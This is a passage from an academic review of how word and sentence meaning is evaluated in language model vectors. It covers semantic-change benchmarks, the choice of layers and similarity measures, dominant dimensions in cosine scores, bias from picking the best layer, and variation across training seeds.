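In *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, Periti and Tahmasebi (2024) tested both measures under the same conditions. They used benchmarks in eight languages, with three pairs of time periods for Russian and two for Norwegian. They gave each model only the sentences that human annotators had judged, instead of searching the full text collections. For the main comparison, they took the vectors from the last layer and did no further training.

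The models were a BERT for each language except Latin, two multilingual models (mBERT and XLM-R), and XL-LEXEME, a version of XLM-R fine-tuned on Word-in-Context data. These are the average correlations, weighted by the number of target words:

| Model | APD | PRT |
|---|---|---|
| XL-LEXEME | 0.751 | 0.693 |
| BERT | 0.449 | 0.406 |
| mBERT | 0.371 | 0.395 |
| XLM-R | 0.316 | 0.381 |

XL-LEXEME is far ahead on both measures, and the four models rank in the same order on each. Two methods that first group the vectors into senses did worse, averaging at most 0.422, even though the human scores for most languages are also based on clusters.

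Periti and Tahmasebi also concluded that APD is the best approach. The evidence is weaker here, because PRT has the higher average for two of the four models. Even with XL-LEXEME, much of APD's lead comes from Russian, which accounts for 333 of the 733 word counts in the weighted average. *LSCDiscovery* (2022), a similar contest for Spanish, explains that the Russian benchmark scores each word by the average human rating of its early–late pairs, without using the clusters. APD is computed in nearly the same way from vectors, so it may have an advantage on that benchmark.

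Excluding Russian and weighting the other seven languages equally would give XL-LEXEME averages of 0.69 for APD and 0.67 for PRT, removing about two thirds of APD's lead. In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the same model on seven languages that did not include Russian, and found 0.635 for APD and 0.643 for PRT. Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from which languages they included and how they averaged the scores.

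### Differences that nobody has explained

Some of the re-run scores are very different from the published ones. For BERT with APD, the best published correlation in German was 0.731, from a study by Laicher and colleagues, but Periti and Tahmasebi got 0.271. In Swedish, the score fell from 0.602 to 0.270. For XL-LEXEME in English, it rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

The re-run scores may differ from the published ones for several reasons. Laicher and colleagues found that replacing words with their dictionary forms helps BERT, but Periti and Tahmasebi left this step out of their re-run. The choice of layer also matters, since English BERT with APD scores 0.563 at the last layer but 0.684 at the fifth. Periti and Tahmasebi attribute some of their higher scores to using only the annotated sentences, which ensures that the model processes the same uses that the annotators judged.

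Periti and Tahmasebi collected five published English results for pre-trained BERT with APD. Four are fairly close together, at 0.489, 0.514, 0.546 and 0.571, and the re-run's 0.563 is within that range. The fifth, from Zhou, Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky, is 0.706. Although Tahmasebi co-wrote both studies, she and Periti write that the disparity "cannot currently be explained".

The gap more likely comes from a step that the papers don't describe, or from an error, than from the small number of target words. If two teams run the same model on the same words and sentences in the same way, they should get the same score, however short the list is. A short list matters more when the words change. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on the contest's 37 English words has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.71, which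 describes how far the score might move with a different sample of words.

However, the teams may not have used the same words. The English list had 37 words in the original contest and 46 in version 2.0.1 of the dataset, which Periti and Tahmasebi used. The Swedish list grew from 31 words to 44. Two papers can both report a score for "the English benchmark" when a fifth of the words in one paper's list are missing from the other's.

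A new version can also change the human scores of words that stay on the list, because annotators have judged more sentence pairs. Schlechtweg, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared XL-LEXEME with a newer model, XL-DURel, on successive versions of the English data in *The LSCD Benchmark*, a shared testbed they have since revised. With APD, XL-LEXEME did better on an older version and XL-DURel did better on the latest one. The latest version should be more reliable because its scores rest on more judgements.

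### What a re-run can and can't settle

The sentence similarity case is easier to interpret because Gao and colleagues changed only one rule, so the reversal between the two whitening methods must come from that rule. Periti and Tahmasebi's study is very useful for comparing models, but it differs from each earlier study in several ways at once. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the drop in German comes from each of the dictionary forms, the dataset version and the choice of sentences. Separating these effects would require starting from Laicher and colleagues' setup and changing one step at a time.

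A re-run also doesn't show which protocol is right. Gao and colleagues argue for "all" because real applications mix topics. This is convincing for a search engine that ranks headlines, captions and forum posts in one list, because it needs cosines that are comparable across them. For someone who compares only headlines with headlines, an average over subsets, such as "wmean", is closer to the actual use. The two rules measure different things, so "all" does not correct an error in "wmean".

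Equal treatment can also disadvantage some models. Periti and Tahmasebi acknowledge that it would be just as fair to prepare the text differently for each language, for example by using dictionary forms in German. Their German BERT might then have done much better. Using dictionary forms may matter less for newer models. In tests on two German datasets, Schlechtweg and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on Word-in-Context data nearly always did best on unprocessed text.

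If the shared data contain mistakes, every model is scored against the same mistakes. Phan-Tat and colleagues found many wrongly labelled words in the English part of SemEval-2020. In "they sail round an Island without landing", for example, "landing" is labelled as a use of the noun "land". For the German word "Seminar", the official scores indicate little change, but they found strong evidence that its meaning shifted from a university department to a course. They also prepared the data in two ways, once keeping the official labels as far as possible and once following a modern parser. All of their models scored higher with the official labels. Those labels may be better, or the scores may be higher only because the human scores were derived from the same labels.

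### Have researchers settled on shared settings?

Researchers studying sentence similarity have partly adopted a single protocol. Gao and colleagues called for one setting and released their code, and some later work adopted it. *SCD* (2022), which presents another method for training sentence vectors, followed the SimCSE protocol "for the sake of comparability". It reports a lead of 0.55 points over SimCSE on one dataset. That lead would be meaningless if the two scores came from different scoring rules, since switching from "all" to "wmean" moves Sentence-BERT's average by 1.3 points.

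But in the same year, *Unsupervised Attention-based Sentence-Level Meta-Embeddings from Contextualised Language Models* (2022) used the weighted averages of both correlations that SentEval reports, so the toolkit may have slowed the change.

Research on semantic change has more shared infrastructure but less agreement on how to use it. *HALTT*, a November 2026 paper on how hateful vocabulary changes, lists SemEval-2020, the Spanish contest and the LSCD Benchmark as standard frameworks. Researchers also have not settled on the best measure. Goworek and Dubossarsky propose two new measures that match each early use of a word with its most similar late use. With XL-LEXEME and compressed vectors, one of these reached 0.694, higher than either APD or PRT.

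The LSCD Benchmark could make results easier to compare, since it puts 20 datasets and the main measures into one program and records the version of each dataset. So far, its results are hard to compare with older ones. XL-DURel was trained on data from many of the benchmark's datasets, so Schlechtweg and colleagues could test it fairly only on a small set of held-out words, and they warn that most earlier results are not directly comparable. The test set for one Swedish dataset contains only two words, so the only possible correlations are 1 and −1, and one variant of a model scored 1 while another variant of it scored −1.

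One remedy is to pool the words from several datasets into one long list. When Schlechtweg and colleagues tried this, some of the differences between models vanished, partly because a few extreme predictions from single datasets harmed the results more in the longer list. They are unsure whether pooling is valid, because it assumes that a given amount of change means the same thing in every dataset.

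## Experiments that change how vectors are extracted and compared

Periti and Tahmasebi's re-run differed from earlier studies in several ways at once. Other researchers have kept the model and dataset fixed and changed only how the score is computed from hidden states, by varying the extraction configuration e or the similarity measure g in score = PERF(f, e, D, g, m).

### Twenty-four ways to get a word vector

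In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared ways of turning BERT's token-level vectors into type-level ones. They built vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in each of six languages (English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish) and tested them on five tasks, though not every task in every language. Four of the tasks compare vectors directly: word similarity, analogies, finding a word's translation, and retrieving documents in another language. For the fifth, they trained a neural network to predict how two words are related, for example as synonyms or as part and whole.

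They varied four components:

- **Model.** Either a BERT trained on one language or multilingual BERT, trained on 104.
- **Context.** Either the model receives the word alone, or the researchers average its vectors from 10 or 100 sentences.
- **Special tokens.** BERT adds a marker at the start of its input and another at the end. The average over a word's pieces can leave both markers out, include the first, or include both.
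- **Layers.** Either a single layer, or the average of all layers from the bottom up to a chosen one.

Three of the components have two options each and the fourth has three, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 configurations. The researchers also tried several cut-off points for the layers, so the number of different vectors is larger.

The choice of layers had a very large effect. For isolated words, averaging the layers up to the sixth gave a mean correlation with human similarity ratings of 0.561, while averaging the top six gave 0.218. The gap is more informative than the 0.561, because the paper doesn't state which languages went into that mean, and the best English score it mentions for the same size of BERT is lower, at 0.518.

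The choices also interact, most clearly in the translation task. The scores below, for English and German, are averages of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct translation in the list of candidates. A perfect score is 1.

| Layers used | Word alone | Average over 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| up to layer 2 | 0.390 | 0.401 |
| up to layer 6 | 0.461 | 0.504 |
| up to layer 8 | 0.472 | 0.532 |
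| up to layer 12 | 0.446 | 0.542 |
| layer 12 only | 0.104 | 0.287 |

Presenting words in sentences rather than in isolation barely raises the score of the lowest layers but nearly triples that of the top layer. Adding layers 9 to 12 to the average lowers the score for isolated words but raises it slightly with 100 sentences. With sentences, the best single layer is the third, which scores 0.400, well below every average that includes six or more layers. Ten sentences did almost as well as 100.

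Including both markers lowered the isolated-word score from 0.446 to 0.313 when the average covered all layers, but only from 0.390 to 0.352 when it stopped at layer 2. Vulić and colleagues recommend leaving the markers out in general, but in relation prediction their English scores with and without markers differ by at most about a point. Perhaps the trained network learned to discount what the markers add.

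The single-language models outperformed multilingual BERT, with an average translation score of 0.402 against 0.277 when both used ten sentences and all layers. This comparison changes the model as well as the extraction, so it belongs with the effects of training.

Differences of this size can decide whether one model beats another. On English and Finnish translation, fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.488. BERT scored lower (0.471) with isolated words and all layers, but higher (0.504) with 100 sentences and the layers up to the tenth. Model size made less difference than the choice of input or the choice of layers. The larger English BERT's best word similarity score was 0.013 higher than the smaller one's, while scores from the smaller model's individual layers ranged from 0.361 to 0.513.

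Vulić and colleagues conclude that information about words in general is concentrated in the lower layers. But in their relation task, isolated-word vectors from layer 12 scored 0.683 in English, compared with 0.718 for the best isolated-word configuration and 0.473 for random vectors. These vectors had scored only 0.104 in translation. The tasks are too different for the contrast to prove much, but it suggests that the upper layers still contain information about words that comparing their vectors directly misses.

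### When one number decides the cosine

The plain cosine has a known weakness with these models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how similar the vectors of unrelated words are. Anisotropy at layer ℓ is

A(ℓ) = average of cos(x, y) over random pairs of token vectors x, y from layer ℓ

If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, A would be 0. For GPT-2, A was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of two random words pointed in almost the same direction.

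A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret. If two uses of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95, the model hardly distinguishes them when random words average 0, but when random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than an average pair of random words. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting A(ℓ) from the average cosine between uses of the same word. The corrected values fell from layer to layer in both BERT and GPT-2, and Ethayarajh concluded that the upper layers are more specific to the context.

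Subtracting the same number from every cosine in a layer makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't change the order of the pairs within that layer, so their Spearman correlation with human ratings stays the same. Checking whether the order is reliable requires examining how much each dimension contributes to the cosine.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this by writing the cosine as a sum with one term for each entry of the vectors:

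cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the total. A single dimension supplied 99.6% of the average cosine between random tokens in layer 11 of XLNet, an older transformer, and 88% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, three dimensions together supplied 97%. In the older word2vec vectors, which don't depend on context, the largest share from one dimension was 3%.

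One large entry can dominate the cosine between two vectors. Suppose word A has the vector (10, 1, 0) and word B has the vector (10, 0, 1). Their dot product is 100 and each has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Without the first entry, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. Now suppose a third word, C, has the vector (2, 1, 0), which differs from A only in the large entry.

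| Pair | Cosine | Without the first entry | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |
| A, C | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |

By the plain cosine, A is closer to B. By either of the other measures, it is closer to C. (Standardising rescales every entry to the same spread. Here the calculation uses only these three words.)

A large entry can cause this reversal when it varies from token to token. If the first entry were 10 for every word, it would push all the cosines towards 1 but leave their order much the same. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this effect by computing the cosines of 500,000 random token pairs, removing the dominant dimension and computing them again. They report r², the squared correlation between the two sets of cosines, which is near 1 if the same pairs remain the most similar.

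For BERT's layer 11, r² was 0.046, so the cosines with and without that one dimension shared less than 5% of their variance. For the last layer of XLNet, r² was 0.028. Removing one dimension from GPT-2's layer 11 left r² at 0.967, but removing three lowered it to 0.352. Lower layers were affected too, with BERT at 0.343 in layer 6. In the input layer, r² was close to 1 for every model except RoBERTa, where it was 0.81.

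The two researchers tested how heavily the models relied on these dimensions by setting single dimensions to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. In XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the dimensions that dominated the cosine had very little effect. BERT showed a smaller mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions. The dominant dimensions mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the input, which have little to do with what a word means.

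### Standardisation and the upper layers

To standardise the vectors, a researcher takes a large sample of tokens and computes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each dimension. Each entry xᵢ is then replaced by

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Afterwards every dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so none can dominate because of its scale.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared plain and standardised cosines with human ratings of 4,577 English word pairs from four datasets, including SimLex-999. For each word they averaged vectors from 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising raised the correlation at every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. Earlier researchers using plain cosines had found that the final layers barely correlated with human judgements, but with standardised cosines the later layers did as well as the middle layers or better.

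This is strong evidence that the upper layers do not lose the meaning of individual words, at least in these models. It also casts doubt on the idea that word information sits mainly in the lower layers, the point on which López-Otal and colleagues found most agreement. Vulić and colleagues measured word similarity with plain cosines, so some of the drop they saw may come from a few dominant dimensions. Their translation and retrieval results may have other causes, and finding out would require repeating the experiments with standardised vectors.

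Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis after removing five dimensions from each model. In every layer, anisotropy then stayed at or below 0.25, and different uses of a word remained clearly more similar than random words. The upper layers may still be more context-specific, but much less so than Ethayarajh's original figures suggested.

The correction also involves choices. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation worked for most models, but not for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary a lot. Another method removes the directions in which the vectors vary most, and its results depended heavily on how many directions were removed. Even plain standardisation requires a sample of text to compute the means.

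Similar effects are possible in models without context. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, point out that if the entries of each vector average about zero, the cosine is practically the same as Pearson's correlation between the two lists of entries. Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers, so they tried Spearman's instead. (This replaces the cosine as the measure of similarity between two words, and is separate from the Spearman correlation used afterwards to compare the results with human ratings.)

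On SimLex-999, switching from cosines to ranks raised the score of GloVe, a set of older word vectors with many outliers, from 40.8 to 46.0. The score of word2vec, which has few outliers, went from 44.2 to 43.9, so the switch moved GloVe ahead of word2vec. Ranks are not better in general, as GloVe's score on a dataset of 65 word pairs fell from 76.2 to 71.0, although that difference was not statistically significant.

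### Why there is no single layer for word meaning

Even with a good similarity measure, the best layer depends on what the vectors have to capture. For a type-level test such as SimLex-999, they have to capture what the uses of a word have in common. The lowest layers are a natural place to look for this, because they contain little context. For a test of word senses, the vectors for the two senses of "bank" have to differ, which is possible only after self-attention has added information from other words.

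A decoder uses its last-layer vector at "bank" to predict the next word, so that vector may reflect what is likely to follow more than what "bank" means.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They put each word in two sentences that used it in different senses and measured the cosine distance between its two vectors at every layer. They also measured how much the model's next-word predictions for the two sentences would differ if it stopped at that layer. In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the predictions kept diverging and differed most near the final layer.

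The late vectors must therefore still contain the distinction, because the model computes its predictions from them. A researcher who compared only last-layer cosines would underestimate the distinction.

Part of the late convergence could be due to the measure. Scott and colleagues used plain cosine distance. Timkey and van Schijndel estimate that random tokens in GPT-2's last layer have an average cosine similarity of 0.885, so distances there tend to be small. The measure probably isn't the whole explanation, because Scott and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues, who corrected for anisotropy and still found that Llama and Qwen models separate senses best before the late layers.

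Some of the sentences are also unsuited to decoders. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, "river" comes too late to affect a decoder's vector for "bank". The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* notes that a low separation score for a decoder doesn't show weak sensitivity to context unless the experiment controls for the word's position.

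*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a cosine-based score that is lower when a model separates senses better. In ELECTRA, another encoder, the score fell to 0.250 at layer 6 and then more than doubled by the last layer. In GPT-2, it was lowest at the last layer, at 0.290. This seems to contradict the late convergence that Scott and colleagues found in GPT-2, but the two studies used different formulas, so both could be right. For BERT, the listed scores are lowest at layer 11, but the caption gives layer 9.

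### Sentence meaning in current decoders

A model produces a vector for each token, so researchers need a way to get a single vector for the sentence. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. With a decoder, researchers can instead use the last token's vector, since it is the only one computed from the whole sentence.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compares the two in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and in models trained specifically to produce text vectors. Each test item has an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

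Mean pooling generally did better than using the last token, especially on items where the distractor replaces a name. The last token was often about as good on items with altered attributes or relations. Mean-pooled scores often dipped around the middle of the network and then recovered, while last-token scores tended to stall or rise slowly over the same layers.

Shared words distorted the similarity scores in every layer, though less in later ones. Models trained for text similarity were nearly perfect when only a name changed, but they still performed poorly when a colour or the roles of subject and object changed. So a high cosine similarity between two sentences may reflect similar wording as much as similar meaning, even in a model built to compare sentences.

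The same paper includes layer-by-layer results on MTEB, a large collection of tests for text vectors. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity were weak at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth and usually highest in the last few layers, though not always in the last one.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of the middle layers. They studied nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each layer and each type of vector, they trained linear classifiers on 24 tasks from the multilingual version of MTEB, such as sorting news stories or recognising sentiment.

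Most studies never mention which type of vector they use. Within a layer, a transformer first adds the result of self-attention to the token's vector. It then passes a rescaled copy of that vector through a small network and adds the network's output to the vector. The usual hidden state is the vector at the end of this process, but researchers can also record the intermediate ones. Odonnat and colleagues recorded eight vectors per layer in nine models. The rescaled copy was nearly always the best, and the usual hidden state was not the best for any model.

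The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. The last column gives the best result across all layers and vector types.

| Model | Hidden state, last layer | Hidden state, 60% depth | Rescaled copy, 60% depth | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
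| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Moving from the last layer to 60% depth helped eight of the nine models, but by 1.3 points at most. Also switching to the rescaled copy raised the gain to between 2.0 and 3.5 points. Using both changes for every model recovered 86% of the possible improvement on average, compared with only 39% when the best layer was picked for each model but the usual hidden state was kept.

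The advantage of the rescaled copy may be related to dominant dimensions. Rescaling brings vectors to a similar length and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. This adds no information about the text, but the weights could shrink dimensions that are too large. That would help a linear classifier much as standardising helps the cosine.

Both research teams found that the last layer is often not the best. They disagree about the middle layers. One team found weak results at 40% to 60% of the depth, while the other found the best results between 50% and 70%. The rescaled vectors can explain only part of this disagreement, because the ordinary hidden state at 60% also usually beat the last layer. The tasks may explain some of the rest, because Odonnat and colleagues used only multilingual classification.

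The next table compares the layer results. The tests differ in more than the kind of meaning, so the table can't show that the kind of meaning alone changes which layer peaks.

| What the vectors had to capture | Models | Where they did best | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity of words, plain cosine | English and Finnish BERT | layer 1 of 12 | Vulić and colleagues |
| similarity of words, standardised | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet | later layers as good as middle ones | Timkey and van Schijndel |
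| difference between senses | GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 | middle layers | Scott and colleagues |
| topic or sentiment of a text | Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 | 50–70% of depth | Odonnat and colleagues |
| paraphrase against similar wording | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | later layers | *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality* |

### Should each model get its best layer?

If the best layer varies this much, using the same layer for every model may be unfair. The Holmes benchmark, for instance, always uses the last layer, which disadvantages a model whose last layer is specialised for predicting the next word. Vulić and colleagues argue that researchers should tune the configuration carefully for each task and language.

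*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which gives similar advice about models, tests how well a probe can detect social bias in the vectors of GPT-2 Small and BERT. On the harder version of the test, the last layer was never the best. Choosing the best layer raised the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a biased example above an unbiased one, by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points. The best layer differed between models and between types of bias. On an easy version, almost every layer was near perfect, so the choice made little difference.

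The argument for tuning is convincing if the aim is to find out how much information a model contains, because a researcher who looks in the wrong place may underestimate it. There is less reason to tune if the aim is to find out how well a model works with its default settings, because the people who use those settings won't tune either.

Tuning the choice of layer also biases scores upward. Suppose each of a model's 12 layers has a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 500 items, each layer's score has a standard error of about 2 points, so some layers will score above 70% by chance. If their errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would average 73.3%. For a 32-layer model with the same true accuracy, the highest would average 74.2%. The deeper model would appear almost a point better only because it has more layers to choose from. In a real model, the layers' errors overlap,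 so the actual bias is smaller.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data, called validation data, and score it on another. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what happens without this step. Their models process recordings of brain activity instead of text, but the selection problem is the same. They define the penalty as

π = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data)

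The penalty averaged 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reached 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on test data changed whether an inner layer beat the output layer. Some of the datasets are small, including a test set of 159 recordings from four people, so a layer is more likely to score well by chance.

In language models, the bias seems to be smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models did not have more layers to choose from. It split the words into three groups and scored each group with the layer that had done best on the other two. Choosing the best layer on the full results instead would have raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

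*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports a similar check on 12 models. The test scores differed from the validation scores by 4.3% on average and by 14.1% at most, but the ranking of the model families did not change. The largest difference may be partly due to the smaller number of test runs.

Inflating scores by one or two points can distort the close comparisons that researchers often report, though it matters little when models are ten points apart. In Odonnat and colleagues' results, Llama 3 3B leads Qwen3 8B by 1.3 points at the last layer. The two models tie when compared using the rescaled copy at 60% depth, and Qwen3 leads by 0.3 points when each model gets its best vector. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best vector requires the test scores, so a lead of 0.3 points could easily be luck.

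Their fixed rule avoids a separate search for each model, but they chose it after seeing the results for these nine models and 24 tasks, so the 86% may be somewhat too high for models outside the study. The benefit of the rescaled copy is unlikely to be due to chance, because the copy was part of the best choice for eight of the nine models. The exact depth is less certain, since the best depth was about 70% for the Qwen3 models and nearer 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and 60% is the average.

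## Experiments that change the model or its training

Every reported result about a language model comes from a particular checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. Training starts from random parameters and presents the texts in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so running the same program on the same data with another seed produces a different checkpoint. A high score from one checkpoint may come from the model's design, its training data or luck.

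### Training BERT 25 times

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact, meaning one checkpoint, from the procedure that produced it. Most published findings about BERT are about a few released artifacts, but readers usually take them as findings about the procedure. To make the procedure testable, the researchers trained the smaller BERT 25 times, varying only the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

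Their main case study shows how misleading one checkpoint can be. They trained a small network on frozen BERT vectors to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little between checkpoints (62.6 ± 1.2%). They also measured gender bias as the correlation between the network's bias for each occupation and the occupation's actual gender balance in US statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across checkpoints, so a researcher with only one checkpoint could have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

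The remedy is to estimate the average over seeds. If L(s) is the score of the checkpoint with seed s, the estimate from n checkpoints is

θ̂ = (L(s₁) + … + L(sₙ)) / n

This average is uncertain because both the checkpoints and the test items are samples. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for both. The researcher draws 25 checkpoints at random from the 25, allowing repeats, draws a new set of test items in the same way, and computes the average score. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how far the estimate could be off.

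If researchers modify each of the 25 checkpoints, they can compare each modified copy with its original. Checkpoints from two different architectures can't be paired this way, so researchers have to draw seeds for each architecture separately. If only one checkpoint of a rival model exists, they can report where its score falls among the 25, but they can't tell how much the rival's scores would vary. Most published comparisons are weaker still because they have only one checkpoint on each side.

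In the case study, further training on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 on average (p = 0.001). The two groups of checkpoints still overlapped, with the modified ones between 0.0 and 0.4, so comparing one random checkpoint from each group could have shown an increase. The researchers also trained 25 new models entirely on text with swapped pronouns. Their bias correlation was slightly lower, at 0.19, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.132). Resampling only the checkpoints and treating the 60 occupations as fixed would have given p = 0.005.

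A larger test set can't remove the variation between checkpoints trained with different seeds. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between two checkpoints then has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2 ≈ 1.7 points, even if both come from the same procedure and the test is infinitely long. Averaging the scores of 25 checkpoints on each side reduces this to 0.34 points.

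### Ten seeds at five sizes

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for decoders in *PolyPythias*. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the same collection of English text. The researchers added nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten seeds per size. Each seed changes both the initial parameters and the way the texts are combined into batches, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

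Probe scores on seven tasks, including coreference, semantic tagging and sentiment, followed much the same path in every run. They began to improve around training step 1,000, rose steeply until about step 10,000, and then stayed nearly flat for most tasks, except in the smallest models.

The models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

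κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Between models that differed only in their seed, κ settled at about 0.5. If there are four equally popular options, pₑ is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions.

Average accuracy on the questions was also similar across seeds, so these results don't show that hidden states are more stable than answers. The difference in stability is mainly between averages and single items, which suggests caution about papers that support a claim with a few example sentences from one checkpoint.

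Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training went wrong partway through, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. A researcher who had only one of these runs might have concluded that larger Pythia models gain little from their size.

The suite stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost, while many current models have billions. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the probing results developed very similarly at all five sizes, and they expect small models to be a good guide to larger ones. That is plausible, but both outliers were at the largest size they tested. Madaan and colleagues report training ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public.

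Meaning may also be more sensitive to the seed than grammar is. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives differed more between seeds than predictions of function words such as "the". For rare words, the models' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. These results concern outputs, and hidden states might behave differently, but most tests of word meaning use the kinds of words on which the models diverged.

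Whether a few seeds are enough depends on the size of the effect. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how models learn constructions with action nouns, reports grammar scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for three seeds. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but in a tenth of the conditions it was at least 0.160. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text changed the BLiMP grammar score by −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed. The same training raised the average on other benchmarks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed.

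Findings about layers may vary less between seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports how similar each layer of a model is to every other layer, and this pattern correlated at about 0.99 between seeds. Disagreements over where meaning is found are therefore less likely to come from random variation in training, though the check covered only three seeds and one model design.

### Encoders, decoders and everything else that differs

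The largest probing comparison of model families comes from the Holmes benchmark. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, Waldis and colleagues found that five encoders had a mean winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for six decoders. A model's winning rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all datasets, in which it scores higher.

A winning rate shows how often a model beats others but not by how much. Three models that score 80, 79 and 50 on a dataset have winning rates of 100%, 50% and 0%, and so do three models that score 80, 51 and 50. Adding a weak model to the benchmark can also raise the rates of the models that beat it.

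Waldis and colleagues attribute the encoders' lead to the direction of attention. A decoder cannot attend to later words, so how much context its vector for "the" can reflect depends on the word's position in the sentence. To support this explanation, they compared how accurately probes identified the part of speech of 20 very common tokens. Accuracy was higher and varied less for BERT and RoBERTa than for GPT-2. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did not match BERT and RoBERTa.

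This is fairly good evidence that attention matters for labelling common words, because size and training data should both have favoured Llama 2. It is weaker evidence about meaning. The models also split words into tokens differently and learned from different texts. Part of the encoders' lead could come from the benchmark using the last layer of every model.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, avoided the last problem by probing every layer of 25 models. They used separate probes to identify a word's lexeme (the dictionary word it belongs to, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For English, linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 across all layers, in both encoders and decoders. Accuracy for lexemes started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders and least in large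 decoders.

The inflection result seems to conflict with Holmes, where the encoders' lead was especially clear in morphology, the structure of words. The tasks differed, but the measures alone could explain much of the gap between the findings, because when every model scores above 0.9, a model can win most comparisons by a point or less.

The lexeme result is hard to attribute to architecture because the models also differed in size and training data. The encoders had 110 to 418 million parameters, and the large decoders about 7 or 8 billion. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many as BERT. The lexeme probes also barely outperformed probes trained on random labels, so much of their accuracy probably came from memorising word forms.

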